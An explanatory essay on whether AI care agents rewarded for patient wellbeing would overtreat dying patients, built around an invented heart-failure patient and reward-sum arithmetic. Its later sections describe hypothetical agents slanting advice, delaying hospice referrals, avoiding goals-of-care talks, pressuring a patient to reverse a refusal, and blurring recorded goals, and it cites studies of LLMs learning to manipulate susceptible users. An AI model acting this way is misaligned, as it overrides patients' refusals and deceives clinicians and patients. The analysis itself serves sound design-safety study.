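# Care agents rewarded for a patient's wellbeing, and overtreatment near death

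## Refusing treatment near death, and what a care agent is

A care agent is an AI system that monitors, advises or treats a patient over time, and can take actions such as changing a prescription as well as answer questions. Developers can train such an agent to raise a score for the patient's wellbeing, and an insurer can pay the agent's operator more when the patient's health improves. Near death, either arrangement might reward prolonging life and penalize stopping treatment at the patient's request, because a dead patient has no wellbeing to score. This could lead to overtreatment, which is treatment that the patient did not want or whose burdens exceed its benefits by the patient's own standards. The risk depends partly on what the score counts and partly on how medicine and the law already handle a patient's refusal.

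Mrs. K., an invented patient, is 82 and has advanced heart failure, meaning her heart cannot pump enough blood for ordinary activity even with full treatment. She is in intensive care, where a drug runs continuously into a vein to strengthen her heartbeat. A defibrillator in her chest will shock her heart if it falls into a dangerous rhythm. Her kidneys are failing, and her doctors have proposed dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood. She is breathless and tired, but she is awake and follows what the doctors tell her, and she says she has had enough.

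### Four decisions

"Enough" could mean any of four things, and they have different consequences.

Under a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order, staff will not try to restart Mrs. K.'s heart or breathing if either stops. The order changes nothing else about her care, so she can still begin dialysis or stay in intensive care. Her defibrillator also stays on until someone reprograms it after a separate conversation.

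A move to hospice is much broader. Hospice is care focused on comfort for people whom doctors expect to die within months, and it usually replaces treatment meant to cure. Palliative care is the wider term for care aimed at symptoms and quality of life. Mrs. K. could have it alongside dialysis and all her other treatments.

She could also decline the dialysis, which has not begun, and keep the rest of her care as it is. Or she could ask her doctors to stop the heart drug she is already receiving. Stopping it might bring death within hours or days, and many families and clinicians find that harder than never starting a treatment, because the patient dies after someone acts. But law and mainstream medical ethics in the United States and England treat the two alike, so a patient who may refuse a treatment may also have it stopped.

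People combine these choices in ways that look inconsistent to others. Mrs. K. might refuse dialysis but keep taking the heart drug until her son arrives from abroad, then go home to hospice. A system that interpreted any one of her decisions as a general wish to die would misunderstand the others.

The decisions are also recorded in different places. Code status is the entry in a hospital chart for what staff should do if the patient's heart stops. "Full code" means that they attempt everything, and a DNR order changes the entry. A hospital order of this kind generally ends when the patient leaves, while a portable medical order remains valid elsewhere. In most US states, the portable order is a form called POLST, which a clinician signs to direct ambulance crews, nursing homes and hospitals on whether to attempt resuscitation and how much other treatment to give. Many English hospitals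 use a form called ReSPECT for a similar purpose, though it contains recommendations rather than orders.

A patient writes an advance directive to say what treatment she would accept, or to name a surrogate, a person who decides for her. It takes effect only if she can no longer decide. Since Mrs. K. can still speak, what she says now overrides anything she wrote before. Her refusal of dialysis may be recorded only as a sentence in a doctor's note, so a care agent that checked only the code-status field could miss it.

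None of the four is assisted dying, in which a doctor supplies or gives a drug to end the patient's life. If Mrs. K. stops treatment, she dies of heart failure. In *Vacco v. Quill* (1997), the US Supreme Court distinguished refusing treatment from assisted dying by the cause of death and the doctor's intent. Assisted dying is legal only in some places and for patients who meet set conditions, often including a terminal diagnosis, while refusing treatment requires no diagnosis.

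### The legal right to refuse

To refuse treatment, a patient must have decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate the particular decision. A patient with capacity has a nearly absolute right to refuse.

A car crash had left Nancy Cruzan permanently unconscious, and her parents wanted her tube feeding stopped. In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), the US Supreme Court inferred from its earlier decisions that a competent person has a constitutional liberty interest in refusing unwanted treatment, and it assumed for the sake of the case that this extended to food and water. But it let Missouri require clear and convincing evidence of what Cruzan herself would have wanted. The ruling therefore protects Mrs. K., who can speak, more firmly than it would if she lost consciousness without having written down her wishes.

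Congress passed the Patient Self-Determination Act in the same year. It applies to hospitals, nursing homes, home health agencies and hospices that take Medicare or Medicaid money. They must tell adult patients in writing about their right under state law to refuse treatment and to make an advance directive. They must also note in the patient's record whether the patient has a directive, and they may not make care conditional on having one.

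In England, a capable adult's right to refuse treatment comes from the common law, and the Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets the rules for it. Clinicians must presume that a patient has capacity, and may not treat someone as incapable merely because their decision seems unwise. An advance refusal of life-sustaining treatment (treatment without which doctors expect the patient to die) binds clinicians if it is in writing, has a signature and a witness's signature, and states that it applies even if life is at risk. If a patient lacks capacity and left no such refusal, clinicians must act in the patient's best interests.

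The UK Supreme Court explained what that means in *Aintree v James* (2013), about a man on a ventilator whose hospital wanted permission to withhold resuscitation and other treatments if he got worse. Lady Hale wrote that the question is whether giving the treatment is in the patient's best interests, not whether withholding it is, because a doctor who gives treatment without consent or that justification acts unlawfully. The decision-maker has to consider the patient's welfare in the widest sense and try to see the treatment from the patient's point of view. An agent designed to assume that prolonging life needs no justification would conflict with English law.

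### Medicare hospice

Suppose Mrs. K. is American and chooses hospice. For Medicare to cover it, she must have Part A, the hospital portion of the public insurance that covers nearly all Americans over 65. A hospice doctor and her own doctor, if she has one, must certify that she is likely to live six months or less if the illness runs its normal course. She then signs an election statement giving up Medicare payment for any other treatment of her heart failure and related conditions. Medicare still pays for unrelated problems, such as a broken wrist. Hospice coverage runs for two 90-day periods and then for as many 60-day periods as she qualifies for, with a new certification for each period. She can revoke her election on any day and return to ordinary Medicare. She does not need a DNR order to enrol.

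In practice, what she loses depends on the hospice. Hospices get most of their money as a flat daily rate, so an expensive drug comes out of their own budget. Some will continue a heart drug like hers because it eases breathlessness, but others won't.

Some patients leave hospice alive. *My Husband Was Kicked Out of Hospice for Dying Too Slowly* (Clark, 2026) describes a man of 73 who refused further surgery on his aorta in January 2026, when one doctor gave him weeks to live. In May his hospice discharged him because he had improved too much to qualify. More than 1.9 million Americans were in hospice in the last fiscal year, and over 80% of them stayed until they died, within four weeks on average. Clark reports that about 6% a year leave because a hospice doctor decides that they have stabilised or improved. An agent that scored entry to hospice as equivalent to death would be wrong about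 those patients. It would also give no value to the last weeks of everyone else, which hospice exists to make bearable.

### Futile, non-beneficial and potentially inappropriate treatment

Mrs. K. wants less treatment than her doctors offer. Intensive-care staff also see patients and families who want more treatment than the staff think is right, and most of the terms for bad treatment near death came from those disputes.

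Five critical-care societies, four American and one European, tried to settle the terms in a joint statement, *Responding to Requests for Potentially Inappropriate Treatments in Intensive Care Units* (Bosslet et al., 2015). They call treatment "futile" only when it cannot achieve its intended physiological goal, which is rare. They call it "potentially inappropriate" when it has at least some chance of producing the effect the patient seeks, but clinicians believe competing ethical considerations justify not giving it. They include the word "potentially" because a clinician's view is provisional until it has gone through a fair process, including a second opinion, review by a hospital committee and a chance to transfer the patient elsewhere.

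By these definitions, dialysis for Mrs. K. is not futile, because it would clean her blood. If she demanded it and her doctors thought it would only prolong her dying, they might call it potentially inappropriate. But she refuses it, and that alone would make it overtreatment, so her doctors need neither term.

"Non-beneficial" is a looser term. *A systematic review defining non-beneficial and inappropriate end-of-life treatment* (Lo, Graves and colleagues, 2022) covers 66 studies of hospital patients near death, with a focus on illnesses other than cancer. Health professionals most often defined non-beneficial treatment as treatment whose burden is likely to outweigh its clinical benefit (32 studies). Patients and families more often meant treatment that did not fit the agreed goals of care (19 studies). A treatment can meet one definition but not the other. In three studies, respondents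 thought it appropriate to attempt a treatment that would probably fail, as long as the patient or family understood the odds and wanted to try. In a Canadian survey of 688 health professionals, 88% accepted a definition that combines the two ideas: advanced treatment that is almost certain to leave patients with a quality of life they have already said is unacceptable.

Lo and colleagues also found 37 studies in which practitioners lacked shared criteria for calling treatment non-beneficial. Estimates of how much treatment near death is unwanted are vague for the same reason. An agent that learned from examples to avoid non-beneficial treatment would also learn vague criteria, because clinicians do not agree on which examples to give it.

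### Care agents in late 2026

A care agent stays with a patient and acts repeatedly. Much of the AI now entering the care of seriously ill people is not an agent. The National Academies' *AI and Human Connection in Serious Illness Care*, a webinar series of October 2026, covered tools that identify patients who might benefit from palliative care, talk with patients, or assist clinicians during a visit. A program that only flags Mrs. K. for a palliative consultation is not affected by what happens to her afterwards. Three overlapping types of care agent matter for her case.

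**Treatment-dosing programs** decide how much of a treatment to give and when. Insulin pumps that read a glucose sensor and automatically adjust the dose to keep blood sugar within a target range are already in everyday use. More ambitious programs for intensive care choose doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Researchers have usually built these with offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent is trained by reward on records of past decisions and does not act during training. They have mostly tested the programs on records too. The designers must express the goal as a number, which often measures whether the patient survives.

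**Language-model care coordinators** talk with patients between visits, watch their readings, and arrange or change treatment. The most ambitious public effort is ADVOCATE, a programme of the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government funder. The American Hospital Association (2026) listed the intended tasks when ARPA-H announced the programme in January 2026. They include connecting to patient records, advising on diet and physical therapy, and writing and modifying prescriptions. The intended patients include older adults with advanced cardiovascular disease who live at home, according to ARPA-H's *Use of AI tools in ADVOCATE proposal reviews*. Mrs. K. would have been one of them before her admission.

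In September 2026 ARPA-H named the teams and committed up to $33.7 million for the first year of a four-year, $62.7 million programme. Three companies will build agents for heart failure. Atman Health is combining a clinical decision engine with language models that patients talk to, and Tempus AI is adding continuous monitoring to its existing patient app. Updoc separates conversation from clinical authority by having a system of clinician-built rules check every action the model proposes before it is carried out. Stanford University will build a supervisory agent to watch the others for unsafe recommendations, while Duke University and Kaiser Permanente prepare to introduce the agents in their health systems. The agents are still in development, and the companies must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 24 months of their contracts. ARPA-H acknowledges that there is no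 clear way yet to ensure such agents work safely at scale.

Its stated aims are fewer preventable cardiovascular deaths, fewer hospitalisations and better adherence to medication. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will independently assess technical performance and clinical outcomes, but the announcement gives no numerical target for any of these aims. ARPA-H funds development by contract rather than paying per patient, and the teams still have to work out with the agency how insurers would pay for a finished product.

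The aims conflict for Mrs. K. If she declines dialysis and dies at home, she avoids another hospitalisation, but her death may count as preventable, depending on how the evaluators define the word.

**Agents paid by outcome** differ from the other two in their financing, not their software. The main example is ACCESS, a ten-year payment experiment run by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. O'Reilly's *CMS ACCESS Model launches in July* reports that it began on 5 July 2026 with nearly 200 organisations, including Headspace, Noom and Withings. CMS pays the organisation, which may employ clinicians with AI tools or offer software that treats patients under a clinician's supervision. CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* describes an FDA pilot that lets manufacturers offer certain devices, which may include some of this software, to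 ACCESS patients before the usual authorisation.

The payment amounts are small and the targets are specific. The amounts and targets in the table come from CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* and apply until the end of 2027. The measures follow the current list in CMS's *ACCESS for Primary Care Providers and Referring Clinicians*.

| Track | Maximum per patient (first year / follow-on year) | Outcomes tied to payment |
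|---|---|---|
| Early heart, kidney and metabolic risk | $360 / $180 | Systolic blood pressure below 130 mm Hg, or down by 15; body mass index below 30 with no more than 5% weight gain, or weight down by 5%; in prediabetes, HbA1c (average blood sugar) below 6.5%; with abnormal blood fats, LDL cholesterol below 100 mg/dL, or down by 30 |
| Diabetes, moderate kidney disease or artery disease | $420 / $210 | The same blood-pressure and weight targets; in diabetes, HbA1c below 7.5%, or down by one percentage point; LDL cholesterol; for kidney function, test results only |
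| Chronic muscle, bone and joint pain | $180 / none yet | Questionnaire scores for pain and physical function |
| Depression and anxiety | $180 / $90 | Questionnaire scores for symptoms |

CMS pays up to half of the money in monthly instalments and holds back the rest until the year ends. An organisation earns the full amount if at least half of its patients meet every target that applies to them. If 40% do, it earns 80% of the full amount. The reduction for missed outcomes never exceeds half of the full amount.

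The list includes neither survival nor general wellbeing. The closest it comes to measuring wellbeing is a single question, in the pain and mental-health tracks, about how much the patient has changed overall since treatment began. CMS collects the answers but sets no target for them.

CMS also keeps most people near death out of the experiment, and Mrs. K. would not be eligible. Its *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* excludes patients from every track if they receive hospice or palliative care, have an order for either, or are frail and aged 81 or over. The heart and metabolic tracks also exclude patients with severe heart failure or advanced kidney disease.

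The rules for patients who leave partway through the year are more directly relevant to refusing treatment. A patient who becomes ineligible is excluded from the success rate, and under the published exclusions, moving to hospice would apparently make a patient ineligible. The organisation would lose some monthly instalments, but the patient would not count as a failure. A patient who simply chooses to quit stays in the calculation and counts as a failure. ACCESS therefore gives an organisation little financial reason to resist hospice, but some reason to talk a patient out of leaving the programme. CMS also says it will look for "patterns of care suggesting excessive treatment intensity" and can remove organisations that persistently overtreat.

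The experiment is moving closer to patients like Mrs. K. Vaidya (2026) reported in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* that CMS will add four tracks in spring 2027, one of them for heart failure. The CMS page for clinicians, updated on 23 October 2026, gives 1 April as the start date but no outcome measures for the heart failure track. In *CMS Adds New Chronic Condition Options to ACCESS Model*, written for the Center to Advance Palliative Care, Bowman and Silvers expect the expansion to have minimal impact on palliative programmes. That is plausible if CMS applies the present exclusions to the heart failure track. If it relaxes them, the choice of outcome measures will matter much more.

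### Reward and return

An agent's reward, unlike a payment to a company, is a number that developers train the agent to maximize. If the reward is based on wellbeing, the agent might receive one number a day, higher when Mrs. K. is comfortable and lower when she is in pain. Return is the sum of those numbers over time. Training pushes the agent towards a high return, so it can learn to accept a bad day now for several good ones later. Developers often discount later rewards, so a good day next year adds less to the sum than a good day tomorrow.

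A reward is survival-dependent if the agent can earn it only while the patient is alive, or if death carries a penalty. A daily wellbeing score is survival-dependent even if its designers never thought about survival, because the scores stop when the patient dies.

When CMS pays for lower blood pressure, an agent's behaviour changes only if its developers train it towards that target or managers keep the versions that bring in more revenue. A language-model coordinator may never have been rewarded for wellbeing, since developers commonly train such models on text and on ratings of their answers, then give them written instructions. The outcomes in the ACCESS table therefore indicate what the operators want, but are only indirect evidence of what their agents would do for a patient like Mrs. K. No known published test has examined how an agent trained to maximise a patient's wellbeing responds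 when the patient refuses treatment.

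## The view that rewarding wellbeing leads to overtreatment

Because there is no direct test, the case for expecting overtreatment rests mostly on arithmetic. An agent that learns to maximize a patient's total wellbeing can raise that total by keeping the patient alive longer, even if the extra days are bad.

### How death ends the sum

Suppose a care agent receives one wellbeing score a day, w₁ on the first day, w₂ on the second and so on, and Mrs. K. lives for n days. The agent's return, G, is:

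G = w₁ + γw₂ + γ²w₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹wₙ

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. At 1, every day counts equally. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) uses essentially the same formula for agents that choose medical treatments. The formula has no term for death. But n is the number of days that Mrs. K. lives, so treatment that prolongs her life adds terms to the sum, and every term above zero raises the return. If an operator collects a monthly fee for each living patient, its revenue is the same kind of sum, in dollars.

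Some invented numbers show the effect. If Mrs. K. stays in intensive care and accepts everything her doctors offer, she lives for 60 days with a wellbeing of 2 out of 10, for an undiscounted total of 120. If she goes to hospice, she lives for 20 days with a wellbeing of 5, for a total of 100. An agent that maximises its return would choose intensive care, even though it rates a day in hospice more than twice as good.

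This result depends on the discount factor. At 0.999 per day, intensive care still scores higher, with about 117 to hospice's 99. At 0.99 per day, hospice scores slightly higher, with 91.0 to 90.6, because heavier discounting reduces the value of the late days that only intensive care provides. A developer who picked one factor over the other for technical reasons would change the agent's advice without meaning to.

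### The zero point

If we subtract 3 from every daily score, intensive care becomes 60 days at −1, a total of −60, and hospice becomes 20 days at 2, a total of +40. A day in hospice is still 3 points better than a day in intensive care, but the agent would now choose hospice. Subtracting anything more than half a point would reverse the choice.

This happens because a change to the daily score is added to the return once for each day the patient lives. Subtracting 3 takes 180 points from the 60-day course but only 60 from the 20-day course. If both courses lasted equally long, they would lose the same amount and the choice would not change.

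Reinforcement learning researchers call a task episodic if it ends and continuing if it does not. *Reward Centering* (2024) gives an episodic example in which an agent crosses a grid and loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, is to take the shortest route. Adding one point to every step makes each step score zero, so wandering scores as well as reaching the goal. In a continuing task, adding a constant does not change how policies rank. The rest of Mrs. K.'s life is an episode, and her treatment partly determines how long it lasts.

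The zero point of a wellbeing scale is the level that counts as no better and no worse than being dead. On a scale from 0 to 10, it is 0 by default, because the agent receives 0 for every day after the patient's death. A day at 2, which Mrs. K. might call misery, therefore counts as two points better than being dead. Moving the zero point to 3 would treat her days in intensive care as a state worse than death, meaning a condition that a person says they would rather die than live in.

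Rewarding the agent for the days after death would have the same effect as subtracting 3 points from every living day. If the agent received 3 points for each day between her death and day 60, intensive care would still earn 120, while hospice would earn 100 plus 40 days at 3, or 220. Hospice leads by 100 points under either scheme, because the choice depends only on the difference in reward between living days and days after death.

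Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a version of this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its surroundings behave. They defined the agent's death as the point after which it observes nothing and takes no more actions. For an agent that maximises return, this is equivalent to entering a state that gives zero reward for ever. The agent therefore avoids certain death if its rewards can never be negative and seeks death if they are always negative, even when nothing else about the agent or its surroundings changes. The same arithmetic applies to a patient's death, provided the score stops or drops to zero at that point. A real agent would be a much less perfect maximiser, though, and might not find the best policy.

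Evidence also comes from working programs. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, examined methods that train an agent to imitate an expert. One common method gives a positive reward at every step, which acts as a bonus for keeping the episode going. In their three-state example, the expert heads straight for the goal, but an agent can collect more reward by doubling back first. With a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route earns more only if the reward for the first step is below about 2% of the reward for the last. The method they examined sets the first reward at about 63% of the last. Another common method gives only negative rewards, and agents then tend to finish early to stop the losses. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these tendencies "survival bias" and "termination bias"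 and traces both to the unstated reward of zero at the end of the episode.

That zero is easy to overlook. According to *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023), treating the value after an episode ends as zero is standard practice, and developers who don't know about the resulting bias could have serious problems in practice. The bias can also make a bad agent look good. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes a pair in which the agent can shuttle between two states until time runs out or end the episode early. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards long episodes does well on the positive task and badly on the negative one, so a developer who ran only the positive task would mistake the bias for learning. Similarly, a care agent that overtreated Mrs.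 K. would show good results if its developer tested it mainly on patients who wanted to live longer.

All of this evidence comes from small artificial tasks, in which the agent can end the episode through one of its ordinary actions. A care agent has much less control over when a patient dies. It also has to learn from data in which length of life depends on many things besides treatment.

### Why reward shaping leaves the choice alone

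Developers often add extra rewards to speed up training, a practice called reward shaping, but these can lead a program to learn something other than the intended task. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), describes a bicycle that loses one point per move and gains 100 at its destination. If it also gains 3 points for each move in the right direction, riding in circles earns more points than arriving. Randløv and Alstrøm saw this happen in 1998, when they rewarded a program for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius.

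Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one form of extra reward never changes which policies are best. The developer gives each state a number, called its potential and written Φ (phi), and on each move the agent receives:

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains informally that each move removes the potential the previous move added. Over a whole episode, everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which no policy can alter, and the potential of the final state. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes this cancellation and notes that developers normally fix the final potential at zero, so the agent cannot affect what remains.

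Suppose a developer wants the agent to consider hospice more often and adds a 25-point bonus for a hospice referral. Hospice now earns 125 points against 120 for intensive care, so the agent chooses it. If the developer instead uses potentials of 30 for being in intensive care, 50 for being in hospice and 0 for being dead, without discounting, the agent gains 20 points when Mrs. K. moves to hospice and loses 50 when she dies, a net loss of 30. If she stays in intensive care, the agent gains nothing before her death and loses 30 when she dies. The totals are then 90 for intensive care and 70 for hospice, which leaves intensive care with the same 20-point lead it had without the bonus.

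Subtracting 3 from every day is different because the agent doesn't get those points back when she dies. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, no other form of extra reward is safe in every environment. So shaping might help an agent learn faster, but if 60 bad days score higher than 20 good ones under the original reward, they will also score higher under a correctly shaped one.

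### What each decision costs the agent

The incentive to resist is much stronger for some refusals than for others. The figures here, also invented, compare each decision with the 60 days of full treatment.

A DNR order affects the agent's reward only if Mrs. K.'s heart stops and resuscitation would have worked. If the chance of an arrest is 20% and the chance of surviving resuscitation is 10%, the order lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.2 × 0.1 × 120, or 2.4 points. That estimate is on the high side because it assumes she would still have all 120 points ahead of her after the arrest. Hospice lowers the reward by 20 points. If her breathing fails, she declines a ventilator, and she dies after two comfortable days at 5 points each, the agent receives 10 points instead of 120, so her refusal lowers its reward by 110 points.

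| Decision | Change in return, scores from 0 to 10 | Change in return after subtracting 3 from each day |
|---|---|---|
| DNR order | −2.4 | +1.2 |
| Hospice | −20 | +100 |
| Declining a ventilator | −110 | +64 |

On the original scale, declining a ventilator reduces the agent's reward about 46 times as much as a DNR order does. A difference of two or three points might well be undetectable in training data, because patients' outcomes vary far more than that. An agent could therefore show no resistance to DNR orders but still resist when a patient refused life support. A developer who tested it only on DNR orders would get a misleadingly good result.

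After the subtraction, every sign in the table reverses. The agent then gains from all three decisions, and gains most from hospice.

### A penalty for death

Some developers score only how the episode ends. In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues published a program for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Riachi and colleagues, the program received +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died, with a discount factor of 0.99.

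If future rewards are discounted, such a penalty gives the agent a reason to delay death even when death is certain. Without discounting, a death tomorrow and a death next month would carry the same penalty of −100, so the agent would gain nothing by delaying. With discounting, a later death carries a smaller penalty. If each step lasts four hours and the discount factor is 0.99 per step, a delay of 30 days is 180 steps. Since 0.99^180 is about 0.16, the penalty shrinks from −100 to about −16. The agent therefore gains about 84 points by postponing the death, whatever the extra month is like for the patient.

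Riachi and colleagues remark that a discount factor this high penalises late deaths almost as much as early ones, but this is true only for short delays. Delaying death by a day reduces the penalty to about 94 points, but over weeks it shrinks much further. With Mrs. K.'s numbers, the penalty would be about 30 points for dying in hospice on day 20 and less than 3 for dying in intensive care on day 60.

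Discounting therefore weakens the incentive to prolong life when the agent collects positive daily scores, but creates one when the agent faces a penalty at death. Nanayakkara (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, notes that developers need discounting for mathematical guarantees but that it makes an agent's estimates hard to interpret. Nanayakkara's own objective is the probability of leaving intensive care alive. If a patient is certain to die there, postponing the death doesn't raise that probability, but making the patient comfortable doesn't raise it either.

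### Forms that resistance could take

How an agent might act on these incentives depends on what its developers allow it to do. It could refuse openly, for example by leaving a dialysis session on the schedule or failing to pass on Mrs. K.'s request for a DNR order. Staff would have a good chance of noticing, and the law supports her.

Slanted advice is harder to spot. An agent could describe dialysis by the share of patients who feel better on it and hospice by the share who die within a month, and both figures could be accurate. It could also mention hospice last, or only if the patient asks.

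Late referral could score higher than either early hospice or intensive care throughout. Suppose Mrs. K. spends 55 days in intensive care at 2 a day and only her last five days in hospice at 5 a day. The total is 135, compared with 120 for intensive care throughout and 100 for early hospice. An agent that maximised this score would recommend hospice about five days before she died, and her record would show a proper referral. The agent would have to predict her death quite accurately, and in practice some patients would die before they were referred.

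An agent might also avoid finding out how a patient is doing or what the patient wants. Riachi and colleagues warn that an agent that orders tests could skip blood tests that might reveal a worsening infection, since bad results would lower its reward. A care agent could similarly put off a goals-of-care conversation, a structured talk in which clinician and patient settle what treatment is for and what the patient would not accept. If nobody raises the subject, Mrs. K. may never get a clear chance to refuse treatment.

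The agent doesn't need to plan any of these, because training strengthens whatever wording and timing tended to come before high returns. For example, an agent could learn to mention hospice late because the patients who heard about it late had lived longer and accumulated more points.

### Changing what the patient wants

An agent could also try to change Mrs. K.'s mind. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that can alter the preferences by which people judge them. In one of its examples, an assistant can expose a user called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first exposure, so the assistant loses 100 points. But that exposure makes him a believer, and each later one earns the assistant 100 points. If the assistant adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, its total is positive from the third exposure onwards,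 although Bob would never have agreed to this before he was converted.

They also proved a more general result, for an agent that can trigger a one-way switch in a person's outlook. If the long-run average reward after the switch is higher than the best available without it, every optimal policy over a long enough period makes the switch.

A theorem about long periods can still be relevant to a patient with days or weeks to live. The agent has little time to make up the points it loses by upsetting her, but if it changes her mind, it also lengthens the period. Say Mrs. K. has declined the ventilator and has two days left, each with a wellbeing of 5. If the agent spends them pressing her to reconsider, each day falls to 3 and it loses 4 points. If she gives in, it gains about 110, so trying raises its expected reward at any chance of success above 4%. Bob became happier with his treatment,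 but the agent makes this gain even if Mrs. K. only stops refusing hers.

The arithmetic is the same whether a patient changes her mind because of pressure or because of help. A doctor who treats Mrs. K.'s pain or depression may also change her mind about dialysis, and most people would call that good care. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their examples. They can retell Bob's story so that the influence seems welcome without changing the mathematics.

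It is also unclear which preferences the agent should follow when a patient's wishes change. If it scores outcomes by what Mrs. K. wanted at the start, it has an incentive to hold her to those wishes. Had she asked for every possible treatment a year ago, it would keep pursuing treatment even though she now refuses it. If it uses her final preferences instead, it gains even more from persuading her. There is also a selection effect, because patients who come to accept unwanted treatment can say so afterwards, while those who refused it and died cannot say they were right. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such rules. Each either encouraged undesirable influence or was so cautious that, in many settings, it allowed the agent only to do nothing, which is hardly neutral for a patient on a continuous heart drug.

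Language models can learn this kind of behaviour. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. An audit of typical conversations could miss that pattern in a care agent, and exhausted or frightened patients may well be susceptible. But those models were rewarded immediately, within a conversation. A wellbeing score measured over weeks gives a much weaker signal about which sentence raised it, so manipulation might be harder to learn.

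Evidence from human participants points weakly the other way. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) reports workshops in which people used an AI agent for advance care planning, which means deciding what treatment they would want in future. Their preferences changed very little, although presenting the agent as personalised may have increased their trust in it. Participants worked through simplified, simulated cases in a single session and could not question the agent's reasoning. The study is better evidence of how people view such an agent than of what an agent would do if its reward depended on changing their minds.

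### Scoring the average day

One reply is that the problem comes from adding up the daily scores, and that developers should score the average day instead. In the original example, intensive care averages 2 and hospice averages 5, so the agent would choose hospice. Subtracting 3 from every day changes the averages to −1 and 2 but leaves the choice the same, so averaging removes the zero-point problem.

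Rewarding the agent for average wellbeing ignores how long the patient lives. For example, Mrs. K. could have 20 days in hospice with a daily wellbeing score of 5, followed by 20 more days at 4 that she would be glad to have. The longer life has a higher total, 180 against 100, but a lower average, 4.5 against 5, so the agent would score higher if she died on day 20. Declining the ventilator and dying after two days at 5 would score the same as 20 days in hospice at 5.

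The same thing can happen across a group of patients. If nine patients score 6 for wellbeing and one scores 2, the average is 5.6. When the patient who scored 2 dies, the average rises to 6, so an operator that reported average wellbeing among living patients would look better after the death.

A developer could try to prevent this by dividing by a fixed period, such as 60 days, whether or not the patient lives that long. Each day after death then counts as zero, so intensive care averages 2 and hospice averages 1.67. Dividing both totals by the same number doesn't change which is larger, so the agent goes back to choosing intensive care.

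### Allowing negative scores

Another reply is to let the scores fall below zero, as they did when the developer subtracted 3. Adding days of severe suffering would then lower the agent's return. For Mrs. K., this gives the right answer, with hospice ahead 40 to −60.

It can also produce an incentive to hasten death. If no hospice would take her and every remaining day scored −1, the agent's highest possible return would be zero, which it would get if she died at once. This is the death-seeking result of Martin and colleagues, applied to a patient. The incentive can arise even when some of the remaining days would be good. Suppose a patient faces 30 days at −1 after surgery and then 100 days at 2. An agent that counted all 130 days would get 170 if she lived, but an agent that counted only the first 30 would get −30 if she lived and zero if she died.

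People also differ over which score should count as zero. Two patients could both report a 2 when one has had enough and the other wants every treatment available. If the developer subtracts 3 from both, the agent gets a higher score from the death of a patient who wants to live. The change could harm even Mrs. K. If she wants to stay in intensive care for ten more days until her son arrives, the agent loses 10 points over those days and would score higher if she left for hospice immediately, whether or not he arrived in time.

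Developers could ask each patient to set her own zero point. The agent would then have an incentive to lower it. If Mrs. K. came to believe that a day was as bad as being dead at 1 rather than at 3, each day she lived would earn the agent two more points. Hospice would be worth 80 instead of 40, and accepting a ventilator would again score higher than declining it, 60 to 8.

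## The view that an agent can serve the patient's own goals

People who are more hopeful about care agents accept that an agent scored on daily wellbeing loses 110 points when Mrs. K. declines a ventilator, but they think the problem is the score. She wants treatment on her own terms, so they think developers should reward the agent for providing that. Such an agent would succeed completely if she declined the ventilator and died comfortably two days later, so it would have no reason to resist her.

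Medical surrogates are already expected to serve the patient's own goals. Under the standard of substituted judgment, they should choose what the patient would have chosen, even if they would choose differently for themselves.

The difficulty is turning that goal into a reward. Developers could try at least four designs. Nobody appears to have tested any of them on patients who refuse treatment, so the case for and against each rests on reasoning, illustrated here with the same invented numbers as before.

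### Scoring agreement with recorded goals

The most direct design compares Mrs. K.'s care with the goals in her record. Suppose a nurse has recorded that she wants comfort and no dialysis, and the agent earns a point for every day her care matches those goals. Twenty days in hospice earn 20 points and 60 days of unwanted intensive care earn none, so the agent arranges hospice.

If her recorded goal had been every available treatment, though, the same agent would have earned a point a day for 60 days. It therefore gains 40 points if she comes to want intensive care, or if someone wrongly records that she does. Counting days rewards survival again, and the agent can collect that reward by changing the recorded goal. Scoring the share of decisions that fit her goals would avoid this, because both courses of care would score 100%.

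The score is easiest to raise when the recorded goals are vague. An agent that helps write the record could learn to enter "wants to feel better", which fits dialysis, hospice and almost anything else. Mrs. K.'s refusal of dialysis would then no longer affect the score, even though nobody had written anything false.

Medical records often misstate patients' wishes, even when no agent has influenced them. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a multicentre study in which patients' stated preferences for care near death matched the orders in their records only 30.2% of the time. An agent rewarded for following those orders would have received full reward for following them all, while acting on the wishes of only about three patients in ten.

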